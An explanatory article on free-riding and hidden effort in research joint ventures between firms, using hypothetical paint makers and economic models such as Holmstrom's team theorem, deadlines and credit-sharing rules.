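# Free-Riding and Effort in Research Joint Ventures

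## What is a research joint venture, and how can a member free-ride on it?

In a research joint venture, two or more firms, often rivals, agree to conduct or pool research and share the results while remaining separate firms. Each member still sells its own products and pays its own staff, so it benefits from the others' contributions but alone bears the cost of its own. A member free-rides when it takes the benefit of the shared project but contributes less than its part.

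*The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa, Sissoko and Song, 2015) gives two reasons why free-riding is harder to detect in research than in a shared kitchen or group coursework. Members contribute mostly people and private technical knowledge, and their partners struggle to judge the quantity or quality of either. Research is also uncertain, so when a project fails, nobody can easily tell whether a member did too little or the project was unlucky.

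### The forms a venture can take

Almost any shared research qualifies as a research joint venture. The definition in the U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993) covers a contract alone between two parties, or even an attempt to make one, as well as a shared facility that patents and licenses its results. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), research is joint if the members form a common team or organisation, hire an outside body together, or divide the tasks among themselves.

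The seven regional US telephone companies founded Bell Communications Research, a shared laboratory, in 1984 (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, 1991). A consortium is a research joint venture with many members, usually with its own staff and budget. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a US computer research consortium that ten computer and semiconductor companies conceived in 1982. Each paid $500,000 for shares in the jointly owned, for-profit organisation, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* MCC spent about $55 million a year, nearly all of it private money, according to the National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992).

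Governments sometimes pay part of a venture's costs. Fourteen semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH, a US chip-manufacturing consortium, in 1987 to work on equipment and production problems, with matching funds from the Department of Defense, according to *1978*, a Computer History Museum page on industry consortia. Europe's Eureka programme, which started in 1985, supports many smaller projects. Miyagiwa and colleagues count 1,716 Eureka ventures up to 2004, with 8,520 participants, including nearly two thousand universities and research institutes. The average commercial venture had five members and ran for about three and a half years, though one venture had 196 members.

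At the other end of the scale, two firms can sign a contract without building anything together. Lehto (2000), in *Pooling of risky assets and the intensity of cooperation in R&D*, analyses a bargain in which each firm runs its own project at its own expense and both promise in advance to share the results.

Members of a research joint venture may do very little of the research together. For *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski read the contracts that US ventures had filed with the antitrust authorities and sorted 128 of them by their terms. In 56, the members handed most of the research to an outside party. Only 19 let scientists or engineers move between the members' sites. In another 19, the members did separate pieces of the work, kept the rights to their own inventions and licensed them to one another, which is close to ordinary trade.

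### Why firms join

The most obvious reason to form a research joint venture is to share costs. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, put car makers' research spending on electric vehicles at £341 billion over five years. As an example of firms that preferred to share, they give Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi, which agreed to invest $26 billion in common vehicle platforms.

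Sharing also saves members from paying twice for the same experiment. Suppose only one of many possible battery chemistries will work, and nobody knows which. Two firms that can each afford to try five will probably both start with the cheapest, and so repeat some of each other's experiments. If they coordinate, they can try up to ten. They may instead try the same five as before and keep the money they save. In Brunner and colleagues' model, the choice depends on how intensely the firms compete and how much it costs them to borrow.

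Firms also join to gain access to what others know. A battery maker and a car maker, for example, each have part of what a good electric car needs. The European Commission expects cooperation to contribute most to technical progress when the parties bring complementary skills and assets. Firms also want access to scarce researchers. Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*, cites earlier research in which MCC's members said that access to limited resources, including researchers, was a main motive for joining.

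A less obvious motive comes from spillovers, meaning knowledge that reaches others without payment. A competitor may read the patent, take the product apart or hire away an engineer. If a firm expects to lose most of an invention's value to spillovers, it may never do the research. A joint venture brings in the eventual beneficiaries at the start and makes them pay a share, as Miyagiwa and colleagues explain. Firms therefore set up ventures partly to stop free-riding on finished inventions, but members can then free-ride on each other's contributions.

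### Two paint makers

Alder and Birch, two hypothetical paint companies, want a water-based primer that keeps steel from rusting. They rent a laboratory, and each agrees to lend it three chemists, share what it already knows, and let the other use the results.

Know-how is useful technical knowledge that a firm holds privately, much of it unwritten. For example, Alder knows which two of the forty additives it tested last year looked promising. One of its technicians has also learned that the resin goes lumpy unless someone warms it first, but has never written this down.

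Birch cannot tell whether Alder's files contain two promising additives or none. It also doesn't know how good Alder's chemists are, though Alder does. Economists call this adverse selection, the problem that arises when a partner has relevant private information. The term comes from insurance, where the customers most eager to buy coverage tend to know that they are bad risks.

Suppose that, once the research starts, a Birch chemist gets an odd reading late on a Friday. The chemist can spend the evening investigating it or write "instrument error" and go home, and nobody will ever know which choice was right. This is an example of moral hazard, in which partners cannot pay for effort directly because they cannot observe or prove it.

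d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Knowledge as a public good*, place the two problems at different stages of a venture. Adverse selection troubles the stage at which members exchange what they know, and moral hazard the stage at which each decides how hard to work on it. Keeping them apart has a practical use, because a payment that coaxes out a member's knowledge can spoil its own or its partners' reasons to work hard afterwards.

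### Three ways to hold back

What Birch can do about a partner who holds back depends on what Birch can see and what it could prove to a judge. These often differ widely. For example, someone who shares an office with a lazy colleague can see that the colleague is lazy but would struggle to prove it in court.

A member can free-ride by sending its weaker researchers. Alder, for example, owes the laboratory three chemists and sends three it can spare. The economists Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig warned in 1990 that a member may contribute its "less able personnel" (quoted by Miyagiwa and colleagues). Miyagiwa and colleagues think partners cannot easily assess the people they get. Cassiman assumes they can, since firms in a specialised field usually have a good idea of who is available. He also assumes that they could not prove a researcher's ability to an outsider.

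The disagreement probably arises because the two sides have different researchers in mind. Cassiman is thinking of scientists who do fairly basic research and publish it, so the whole field can read their work. A development engineer whose best ideas went into a confidential production process has no such public record. In either case, a court could check countable terms, such as whether Alder sent three chemists with doctorates and ten years' experience for two years. It could not check whether they were Alder's best three, because it would have to know about the chemists Alder did not send. The worry is real, since Bhattacharya and colleagues report that MCC's own founders were at first reluctant to send their best researchers.

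**Underreporting findings.** Alder hands over thirty-nine test results and leaves out the best one. In the model of Bhattacharya and colleagues, a firm can conceal knowledge but cannot exaggerate it. If Alder claims to have a better additive, Birch can ask to see it, but Birch cannot ask about one that Alder never mentions. Birch may also be unable to rank the members by what they brought, since a firm that learns quickly can present what it has just heard from a partner as something it already knew.

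A court can judge this kind of case a little more easily if the secret leaves evidence. If Alder patents the missing additive a month after the venture closes, dated laboratory notebooks might settle whether Alder already had it during the venture. But Birch may never find out if Alder only uses the additive in a factory.

European law shows the limits of formal rights to a partner's knowledge. To qualify for the European Commission's exemption from EU competition rules, members of a research agreement must promise one another full access to the final results. If they will exploit those results separately, they must also share any earlier know-how that is indispensable for doing so. But the Commission defines know-how as information that is secret, substantial and "identified", meaning described fully enough for others to check. Alder's file of test results could meet that standard, but the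 technician's trick with the warm resin does not, and a firm can withhold that sort of knowledge without lying.

The promise of full access leaves a venture that relies on the exemption little room to punish a lazy member by shutting it out of the results. The Commission lets members compensate one another for unequal contributions, as long as the price does not effectively block access, but they would first have to agree on who contributed less.

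**Shirking on shared tasks.** A member may send the right people, and they may share what they know, but not try very hard. Perhaps they are distracted by projects at their own employer, which decides their promotions. Partners in the same room will notice some of this, but partners in another country will notice much less, and every Eureka venture must include participants from at least two countries. A court could use timesheets to verify that a chemist spent forty hours a week in the laboratory, but not how much thought went into the work.

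A failed project is weak evidence of slacking, because research often fails even when everyone works hard. Suppose the primer project fails half the time when everyone works hard and 60% of the time when one member slacks. If Birch starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alder is slacking, one failure should raise that estimate to about 55%, and three in a row would raise it to only 63%. No judge would award damages on that evidence, and a sensible partner would hesitate to leave the venture over it.

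Lehto argues that when firms can verify results but not effort, their contracts can require them to share what they find but can't make them look for it. Given a few assumptions about how the members divide the proceeds, economists can prove that this leads them to put in too little effort.

The three kinds of holding back overlap in practice. A member's choice of whom to send is hidden from its partners, as slacking is, and it depends on the member's private knowledge of how good its staff are. A member that sends weak staff also has an innocent explanation for slow progress.

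### What rivalry adds

Nothing so far requires Alder and Birch to be competitors. A member will skimp on effort because effort costs money, whatever its partner sells. If the members are rivals, they also have a reason to withhold things that cost almost nothing to share. Alder has already paid for last year's tests, and handing over the file would take an afternoon, but it may refuse because the file would help Birch take its customers.

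Whether Birch can buy the secret from Alder depends on how closely the two firms compete. Suppose the primer would earn Alder $10 million if only Alder had it. If both firms have it and their paints are nearly identical, they undercut each other and earn $3 million each. Sharing then costs Alder $7 million and brings Birch $3 million, so no price would leave both better off. Now suppose their customers barely overlap, and each would earn $6 million if both had the primer. Sharing then costs Alder $4 million and brings Birch $6 million, so both would gain from a deal at $5 million. Without payment, Alder earns more in both markets by keeping the secret.

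Brunner and colleagues similarly find that the effect of a joint venture depends on how intensely firms compete. A firm that innovates alone can gain an advantage over its competitors, whereas members of a venture have agreed in advance that none of them will gain one over the others. In their model, joint ventures raise the chance of an innovation when competition is weak, but when it is intense they do so only if outside finance is expensive enough. The model leaves out free-riding because it assumes that the venture chooses projects to maximise the members' combined profit. Real members choose for themselves, so the results are best read as what a venture could achieve if every member did its share.

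Firms seem to write their contracts with the danger of free-riding in mind. Majewski measured rivalry by how far a venture's members came from the same industry, and found that it explained which ventures outsourced their research to an outside party better than any other factor in the analysis. For an average venture, one standard deviation more rivalry raised the chance of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. Ventures among rivals were also less likely to let scientists move between members. Outsourcing addresses all three kinds of holding back, because each member owes only cash, which is easy to verify. But the members then learn little from one another, which was one of the reasons to join.

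Members may have outsourced research for other reasons. Some research is better suited to a contractor, whoever pays for it, and several of the outsourced projects concerned pollution rules that applied to a whole industry, though Majewski still found a link between rivalry and outsourcing after accounting for these. Only about 15% of registered ventures had filed their contracts. A contract also records how members arranged the work before it began, so it can show that they feared free-riding but not how much occurred.

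## Why do partners put too little effort into a shared project?

A member that pays for all of its own effort but keeps only part of what that effort earns will stop sooner than its partners would like. Holmstrom showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no sharing rule, or agreed division of the earnings, can solve this problem if effort is hidden and there is budget balance. Budget balance means that the members divide exactly what the venture earns, with nothing added or destroyed.

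### A venture with four members

Suppose two more paint companies join Alder and Birch. Each of the four chooses an amount of effort, e, which costs it e²/2, and every unit of effort adds 10 to the value of the results, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Because the cost depends on the square of effort, each extra unit costs more than the last. The first hours come from chemists with little else to do, and later hours come from chemists whose employer badly needs them for its own work.

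At effort e, a little more effort costs about e per unit. The group gains from more effort as long as that cost is below 10, so the efficient level, which maximizes the members' combined gain, is 10 each. The results are then worth 400 and the effort costs 200, leaving a joint surplus of 200.

Now suppose the four members split the value equally. Each gets back only 2.5 for every unit of effort it adds, so it stops at 2.5 units. The results are worth 100 and the effort costs 12.5, which leaves a surplus of 87.5. All four would gain if they all worked four times as hard, but a member that did so alone would lose about 6 instead of gaining about 22.

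Unequal percentages don't help. If Alder gets everything, it works at 10 and the others do nothing. The results are again worth 100, but the surplus is only 50 because Alder has worked all the expensive late hours itself. In this example, total effort is the same for any fixed percentages, and its cost is lowest when they are equal.

Adding members makes the gap wider:

| Members | Effort each, with equal shares | Surplus reached | Surplus possible |
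|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 87.5 | 200 |
| 10 | 1 | 95 | 500 |

The four members here still do some work under pure self-interest, although Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, describe that outcome as "universal shirking". The venture may also be well worth joining. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 2.5 to every firm that can use the results, even if other firms use them too. A firm working alone would choose an effort of 2.5 and gain about 3. Inside the venture it chooses the same effort but gains about 22, because it also gets the other three firms' results.

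### Why no sharing rule can fix it

Fixed percentages are only one kind of sharing rule. The members could agree on bonuses for reaching a target, fines for missing it, or a formula that nobody outside the legal department understands. Holmstrom's theorem rules out all of them, under assumptions that Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out in lecture notes that fill gaps in the original proof:

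- There are at least two members, and they can see the total value of the results but not each other's effort.
- More effort from any member always raises that value, though extra effort may add less and less.
- Each member cares only about its money and its own effort, which never gets cheaper as it does more.
- The efficient plan needs some effort from everyone and yields a positive surplus.

Value and cost also have to change smoothly with effort, but the sharing rule doesn't.

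The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that under some rule, every member choosing an effort of 10 were an equilibrium, meaning that no member could gain by changing its own effort while the others kept to theirs. The results would be worth 400. If Birch cut its effort to 9, it would save 9.5 in costs (50 minus 40.5) and the results would be worth 390. To deter Birch, the rule must therefore pay it at least 9.5 less when the results are worth 390 than when they are worth 400.

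But the results would also be worth 390 if Alder or either of the others had slacked. Nobody can tell which member it was, so each of the four payments must fall by at least 9.5, or at least 38 in total. Budget balance requires the payments to fall by exactly 10 in total, the amount the venture has lost, so no rule can meet both conditions.

The same problem arises with other numbers. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs a member about as much as it earns the group. To keep effort at that level, each member must stand to lose nearly the full value of any shortfall. With n members, total payments would then have to fall by nearly n times the shortfall, but under budget balance they fall only by the shortfall itself. Fines don't solve this, because budget balance requires that another member collect them.

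A shorter version of the argument uses calculus. Each member's payment must rise by a dollar for every extra dollar the results are worth, but all the payments together can rise by only a dollar. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. The longer argument also covers contracts that aren't smooth, such as those with a bonus that starts abruptly at a threshold.

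Border's version leaves out luck, which plays a large part in research. The argument still holds, with average payments replacing certain ones, if every member's effort changes the odds of success in the same way. It can fail if different kinds of slacking have different visible effects. For example, if a primer peels when the chemists were careless but clogs the spray gun when the engineers were, the type of failure is evidence of who caused it. The economists Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews showed in 1993 that partners can often get close to efficient effort while keeping the budget balanced, by planning small departures from efficient effort that make a slacker easier to identify.

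Direct evidence of effort is better still. In the model of *How to share it out* (2017), a balanced rule brings about efficient effort when payments can depend on some statistic of the members' efforts. A venture that can find such a statistic, something better than a timesheet, largely avoids the problem of partners putting in too little effort.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, analyses another exception, a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when results fall short. If the contract picks the spared member at random, the money stays inside the group, yet every member fears being punished. This can produce efficient effort if the members dislike risk enough and have enough to lose. A board of directors seems unlikely to sign such a contract for something as uncertain as research.

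Members may also care about each other. If each of the four valued its partners' gains a third as much as its own, a unit of effort would feel worth 5 instead of 2.5, and effort would double. Yu and Pant's model of teams includes this kind of loyalty and a second effect that makes work for the team feel less burdensome. Across 3,125 settings of the model, highly loyal members typically put in about 15 times as much effort as members with little loyalty. That number depends on how strong the model makes loyalty, and the main application is to software developers. A company may care much less about a competitor than a programmer does about a colleague. The model also doesn't establish how much members of real consortia contribute, which is an empirical question.

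### When competition passes the gains to customers

So far the members have kept everything their research earns. Members that compete with each other usually can't, because they undercut one another's prices. Suppose that, for every unit of effort, competition passes 1 of the original 10 on to customers for each member that has the results. With four members, customers get 4 and the members keep 6.

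The effort that maximizes the members' joint surplus then falls from 10 to 6. With equal shares, each member gets 1.5 per unit and chooses an effort of 1.5, so the joint surplus is 31.5 instead of a possible 72.

These two losses need different remedies. A contract that could enforce effort would raise it from 1.5 to 6, and the members would not want to go further. The best effort for members and customers together is still 10, because the customers' gain counts too. Governments therefore have a reason to subsidise research among rivals even when the rivals trust each other completely. They also have a reason to be careful about the size of a venture, since in this example one with ten members would pass on its entire value to customers, and nobody would work.

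### Bringing in an outsider

Holmstrom's theorem depends on budget balance, so a contract that drops this condition can avoid the problem. The four original members, without the losses to competition, could agree that each receives 100 if the results are worth at least 400 and nothing otherwise. A member that works at 10 gains 50. If it worked even slightly less, it would lose the whole 100, so it keeps working at 10. Border gives a general version of this contract.

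This contract has several problems. If each member expects the others to do nothing, it will do nothing too, because reaching 400 alone would cost it 800. Members who had done their part would also lose their pay if bad luck kept the results below 400. And if the results come to 390, the members are supposed to throw them away. That would be foolish, so they would probably tear up the contract and split the money. Each member can foresee this, so the threat stops working. Holmstrom (1999) returns in *The Firm As A Subeconomy* to the problem that such a penalty works only if people believe the team would destroy its own output.

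An outsider who gets the money when the team falls short has no reason to abandon the contract. In his 1982 paper, Holmstrom argues that filling this role is a central job of the principal, the person or company that hires the team. The principal runs payment schemes that do not balance the budget, meaning that the team's pay does not always add up to the value of what it produces.

With the same four members, the outsider could take the results and pay each member the full value of the results, not a quarter of it. In return, each member would pay the outsider a fixed fee of 300. Each member now earns the full 10 from an extra unit of its own effort, so it chooses effort of 10. The results are worth 400, and each member receives 400, pays the 300 fee and bears effort costs of 50, which leaves it with 50. The outsider takes in 1,600 (results worth 400 and fees of 1,200) and pays out 1,600.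 A slightly higher fee would give it a profit.

This works perfectly in theory, but in practice someone has to promise 1,600 on a project worth 400, and each member has to put up 300 in the hope of gaining 50. Each member also carries the risk of the whole project, although firms often join ventures to spread risk. Rasmusen points out that budget-breaking contracts do not generally produce efficient effort when members are risk-averse.

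A deeper problem is that the outsider wants the project to fail. Each unit of lost effort reduces the value of the results by 10 but saves the outsider 40 in payments, for a net gain of 30. If the outsider secretly offers Birch 60 to do nothing, Birch will accept, because it gives up 100 in payments but saves 50 in effort and so ends up 10 better off. The outsider gains 300, or 240 after paying the bribe. The other three members work as hard as before, and each loses 50.

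Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that schemes that rely on an outsider are less common than plain supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising, because the outsider also poses a moral hazard. Members who suspect that the outsider might sabotage the project have less reason to work.

Holmstrom concluded that companies whose owners are partly separate from their workers should have an advantage over partnerships, in which the people who do the work divide what it earns. A research joint venture is usually more like a partnership. At MCC, for example, the members held the shares, so there was no outside owner to pay for a shortfall or profit from one.

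A government is a more plausible outsider than a private investor because it has ample funds and usually wants the research to succeed. Lehto argues that an efficient subsidy should depend on monitored effort or, if effort can't be monitored, on observed success. Matching the members' cash does less to encourage hidden effort, because a firm can collect the match and still send chemists who spend the day on the firm's own problems.

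Repeated dealing is another standard remedy, which *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) describes alongside the outsider. Partners who want the relationship to continue keep paying bonuses, which can in principle restore efficient effort.

### Models that assume the problem away

Much of the economic theory of cooperative research rules out free-riding by assumption. In one of the field's standard models, published in 1992 by Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang, the members of a venture choose their research spending together to maximise joint profit. No member can free-ride, because none decides for itself how much to do. As Lehto explains, this amounts to assuming that firms can observe each other's real investment in research, in which case they can write it into a contract and have a court enforce it.

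*Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) restates the earlier finding that product prices are lower when firms share all their research information and coordinate their investment than when they only share information. But a venture whose members promise to coordinate and cannot check on one another may be closer to information sharing alone. The finding therefore applies best to ventures funded with cash, such as those that pay an outside laboratory, and less well to those that rely on scientists lent by their members.

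Kamien, Muller and Zang studied how cooperation affects prices and research when firms compete in the product market, and leaving out hidden effort made that question easier to answer. That omission becomes a problem when someone uses their results to predict how a venture will perform.

Lehto lets firms choose how much of their results to share. Suppose a firm, Alder, is working on an invention that is worth $10 million to it if it keeps the results to itself and $5 million if it shares them fully with its partner, Birch. Hard work costs Alder an extra $1.5 million and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. That adds $2 million on average if Alder keeps the results, which justifies the cost, but only $1 million if it shares them fully, which doesn't. Hard work breaks even when Alder shares about half.

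Firms in this position can either share little and work hard or share everything and put in less effort. The firms Lehto describes share only because they dislike risk, and a stake in two projects is less risky than owning all of one.

Monitoring can produce both effort and sharing. In an extension of the model, each firm receives a signal about its partner's effort and may cancel the sharing agreement if the signal is bad. Risk-averse firms can choose to work hard and share fully even if the signal misses some slacking. But Lehto assumes that a bad signal always means the partner slacked. Real evidence is seldom so clear, and a firm that wanted to leave for other reasons could claim to have seen a bad signal.

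Firms that can't enforce effort can still choose the form of their contract. Karl Morasch studied this choice in *Moral hazard and optimal contract form for R&D cooperation* (1995). In 2002, Maite Pastor and Joel Sandonis compared joint ventures with cross-licensing, in which firms license their separate inventions to one another.

The four-member example suggests when licensing might work better. Suppose each member works separately and each unit of effort produces something worth 2.5 to each of the four firms. A member that uses its own result and charges the other three 2.5 each earns the full 10, so it chooses efficient effort with no outsider involved. But this works only if everyone can tell whose work produced which result, and if the owner can charge close to what the result is worth. Results are easier to trace to a member when the firms use separate laboratories instead of a shared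 one, but then the chemists no longer learn from working side by side.

### Projects that nobody starts

Weak effort can also stop a venture from forming. Suppose the four members first have to spend 100 on a laboratory. The project would leave them 100 ahead with efficient effort but 12.5 behind with the effort they will actually choose, so they never build the laboratory. The same would happen at any set-up cost between 87.5 and 200. This loss won't show up in studies of existing ventures, since there are few records of projects that nobody starts.

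Lippert (2005), in a chapter of *Essays in Industrial Organization* based on work with Simona Fabrizi, models two entrepreneurs who choose between separate research projects and a joint one. In a joint project, they can use only one entrepreneur's research unit and save the fixed cost of the other, or use both units, whose work may overlap. They choose a joint project when it is valuable enough or when the two units' work overlaps little.

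When effort is hidden, a joint project needs a greater value or larger synergies (gains from combining the two units) to be worth choosing, so fewer go ahead. Entrepreneurs less often choose projects that would use both units' synergies than would be best for society. Merging the two companies doesn't remove the problem. In another chapter, Lippert finds that companies run by hired managers merge less often to exploit synergies than companies run by their owners, and more often purely to gain market power.

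## What happens to effort when research takes years and may fail?

The paint makers in the previous section chose their effort once and knew what it would produce. In a real laboratory, they would choose again every month, and the primer they want might be impossible to make. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, model partners in this position who cannot see each other's effort. In their model, free-riding makes partners procrastinate as well as work less. Their combined effort declines over time, though it never quite stops before the project succeeds, and adding partners delays success.

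### How failure lowers hopes

Let p be the partners' belief that the project is feasible, and let λ be the chance that a month's work succeeds if it is. After a month of work without success, the new belief is

p′ = p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the project is feasible but the month's work failed. The denominator adds the chance that the project is impossible. If the partners start with a belief of 0.5 and λ is 0.2, their belief falls to 0.44 after one failed month, 0.39 after two and about 0.34 after three.

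The formula counts only months in which somebody worked. If every chemist spent three months on something else, those months provide no evidence about the primer. Partners who cannot see each other's effort have to base their belief on the work they think the others did.

### Why each partner waits for the others

Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn show in *Delay and Deadlines* (2014) that a firm can gain by waiting even when everyone knows that the project is feasible. Suppose that finding the right formula is worth $300,000 each to Alder and Birch. Each firm can lend up to one full-time chemist, who costs $20,000 a month and has a 10% chance of finding the formula in any month. Every month of delay costs each firm $4,000.

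If Alder postpones a month's work, Birch may succeed in the meantime and save Alder the 20 that the work would cost. When Birch's chemist works on the project one day a week, Birch has a 2% chance of succeeding that month, so postponing saves Alder 0.4 on average. But it also delays Alder's own 10% chance of success by a month, which costs 0.4. So when both firms work one day a week, neither gains by doing more or less. If Birch did more, Alder would prefer to wait.

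The formula takes 25 months to find on average, instead of the five months two full-time chemists would have needed. Each firm gains 100 instead of a possible 180. The venture is still worth joining, since a firm working alone would gain only 60.

More partners can slow progress for the same reason. With four firms, each has three others to wait for, and each lends its chemist for only a third of a day a week. Together they do less research than two firms did, and the average wait rises to more than three years. Each firm still gains 100, so the original pair is no better off with the two new partners.

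Doubt about feasibility gives partners another reason to wait. If Birch works for a month and fails, Alder learns that the primer is less likely to be possible and may save its own money. Each failure also makes another month's work worth less, so a partner will do it only if it expects the others to do little. Effort therefore tapers off, but it doesn't stop outright, because partners who work less also become pessimistic more slowly.

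### Why watching a partner may not help

Bonatti and Hörner find that better monitoring does not necessarily make partners work harder, and the belief formula suggests why.

Suppose Alder and Birch would each pay for another month's work at a belief of 0.5 that the project can succeed, but not at 0.44. It is Alder's turn. If Alder works and fails, the belief drops to 0.44 and both give up. If Alder does nothing and Birch can see this, the belief stays at 0.5, so Birch does the work instead. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) gives a similar example.

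Now suppose Birch can't see what Alder does. If Alder slacks, Birch assumes that Alder has worked and failed. This discourages Birch in a way that open slacking wouldn't, and Birch gives up too. Alder has saved a month's wages but lost the chance that Birch would find the primer.

This argument applies to partners who can observe each other's effort but cannot punish slacking. If they could prove slacking in court, or end the venture over it, monitoring would help for the reasons in the previous section.

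Renault and colleagues also study the reverse case, in which players see each other's work but not the results. Players always experiment at least as much as they would if results were public, and sometimes more than is good for the group. A player that keeps experimenting seems to have had a success, which encourages the other to try again. But each player earns from its own experiments instead of sharing one project, so the result applies more directly to firms exploring the same technology separately than to a joint laboratory.

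### When a deadline helps

A deadline limits how long partners can wait for each other. Whether it leaves them better off depends on what they know.

In the example with a feasible primer, a deadline of about four months would make both firms lend their chemists full time, as long as both would immediately see any success. But they would have a 44% chance of ending with nothing, and each firm's average gain would be 100, the same as without a deadline. A shorter deadline would leave them worse off.

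If the project may be impossible, a deadline can raise the partners' gains. Without one, the partners in Bonatti and Hörner's model work so slowly that they take too long to find out whether the project is feasible. But the deadline may also make them abandon a feasible project.

Deadlines can also help when partners hide their successes, the main subject of Campbell and colleagues' paper. Suppose each firm sees only its own chemist's results, and a second formula would be worth an additional 100 to each firm. If Alder finds a formula and announces it, Birch will stop looking, because a month's work costs 20 and now earns only 10 on average. If Alder keeps quiet, Birch will keep looking while Alder's chemist can rest.

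The best deadline in this example is about seven months. Both firms work full time until they succeed, neither announces a success before the deadline, and each gains about 122, compared with at most 100 if every success were public. Secrecy helps because a firm that succeeds can stop work and still benefit from its partner's effort, which makes success worth pursuing.

Secrecy also causes waste. By the deadline there is a one-in-four chance that both firms have succeeded, and they may have spent months doing no research while each waited for the other. A longer deadline makes this worse. As the deadline increases from seven months to just over a year, the firms do the same total amount of work but take longer over it. With even longer deadlines, they start by working one day a week and announcing any success at once, then keep successes secret in the last year or so. Campbell and colleagues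 connect this pattern to Parkinson's Law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

There is some evidence that teams rush before deadlines. *iGEM* (2023) studied 2,011 teams in a student synthetic biology competition, who document their projects on shared web pages. The rate of editing roughly doubled each time the remaining time halved. This fits the theory, but people also write up their work at the end for less strategic reasons, and editing a page isn't the same as doing an experiment.

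The case for staying silent about a success is weaker if the news makes others more eager to search. In the experiment in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), people searched for treasure significantly more often just after another player had found some. Players in that part of the experiment were neither competing nor sharing a prize, so one player's find did not make another's search less valuable. In a laboratory, one chemist's success may also show another where to look. Campbell and colleagues leave this out, since each success in their model is worth less than the one before and does not make the next one easier.

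### When a small improvement slows research

A venture may also produce a series of improvements to something its members already use. Suppose Alder and Birch share a coating process, and each can assign its staff either to run it or to improve it. If the process earns a firm 10 a month, a month of full-time research costs it 10 in lost earnings. After a small improvement raises earnings to 12, the same research costs 12, although the next improvement is no easier to find.

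*Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) shows that a small improvement to the process can leave every member worse off. Each member earns slightly more but loses much of the research the others would have done. This can happen only if improvements come in separate steps of unpredictable size, so that a small one can arrive first and reduce the effort put into finding a large one.

Curello then lets members discard an improvement after seeing how small it is. Although this wastes some improvements, effort and payoffs rise. A member that finds a trivial improvement no longer has to share it and cause a slowdown, so searching becomes more attractive to everyone. If there are enough members and improvements vary enough in size, members do better than in any equilibrium where they must disclose everything.

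The same holds if members conceal improvements instead of discarding them, provided they can't secretly develop what they have hidden. That condition is hard to meet among rivals, because a firm that can legally hide a small improvement can also hide a large one and use it in its own factory. A consortium could get some of the benefit more safely by letting members withhold minor results until a scheduled release, though they would have to agree on what counts as minor.

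### How to divide the credit

Equal shares of the reward encourage partners to wait, because each gains as much from another's breakthrough as from its own. Giving the whole reward to whoever makes the breakthrough leads partners who fear losing to keep working on a project after they should have abandoned it. Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, finds a division between these extremes that produces efficient effort.

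Wu's rule gives each of the other partners what it would have earned from its ordinary business without the research, and gives the finder the rest. Suppose four firms each earn 10 a month from ordinary work, and a breakthrough would raise their combined earnings to 100 a month. The finder would get 70 and the other three 10 each. Because a partner's success leaves the others no better or worse off, they have no reason to wait for it or to race to succeed first. The finder's 70 is its usual 10 plus the group's whole gain of 60, so each firm has an incentive to work when that is best for the group and to stop when it no longer is.

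The rule works even if nobody can observe effort, and it pays out exactly what the research earns. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule it out because the theorem assumes that team members see only their total output, and here the partners can tell who made the breakthrough. If they can't identify the finder but can observe effort at the moment of the breakthrough, Wu shows that they can instead divide the credit by how hard each was working then.

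The finder may be hard to identify when chemists share a bench. If a Birch chemist makes the primer work after an Alder chemist suggests warming the resin, both firms have a decent claim to the 70. A large reward for the finder would also encourage the Alder chemist to keep the next suggestion private. Wu's model does not include this effect because its partners contribute only effort. The rule also fails when some partners are better at the research than others, because one bonus cannot suit them all. Like licensing, the rule works best when members use separate laboratories.

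### Designing a venture

The models can help in choosing among deadlines, stages, reporting rules and exit terms, but they do not support one set of terms for every venture.

A deadline is most useful when members are unsure whether the project can work, or when they can hide their successes. It is less useful if they can write a good sharing rule. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, finds that deadlines do not benefit a team that can design its contracts optimally and whose members can adjust their effort often. This result requires that the team can treat members differently, as Wu's rule does once somebody makes a breakthrough, so members who insist on equal shares need a deadline more.

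Stages can help by making progress visible. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the partners see nothing until the breakthrough, so they only grow more discouraged as the months pass. Georgiadis shows in *Projects and Team Dynamics* (2014) that team members who can see their progress work harder as they approach completion. Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, find the same pattern when a funder designs the best contract for a single worker whose progress is public but whose effort is hidden. The funder still abandons the project after smaller setbacks, and chooses a less ambitious goal, than it would if it could see the effort. A venture can therefore gain from tests that members cannot easily fake, such as whether the primer survives a month in salt water.

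Members can also divide the stages among themselves. Hörner and Bonatti (2009), in an earlier version of *Collaborating*, find that doing tasks in sequence reduces free-riding. When there are two competing approaches, postponing collaboration may be better. Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2025), in *Fostering collaboration*, model two workers with separate projects and find that the manager should let them compete until one project is far enough ahead, then have both work on it permanently. The necessary lead changes over time. The venture wastes some effort on the losing approach but learns more before it commits.

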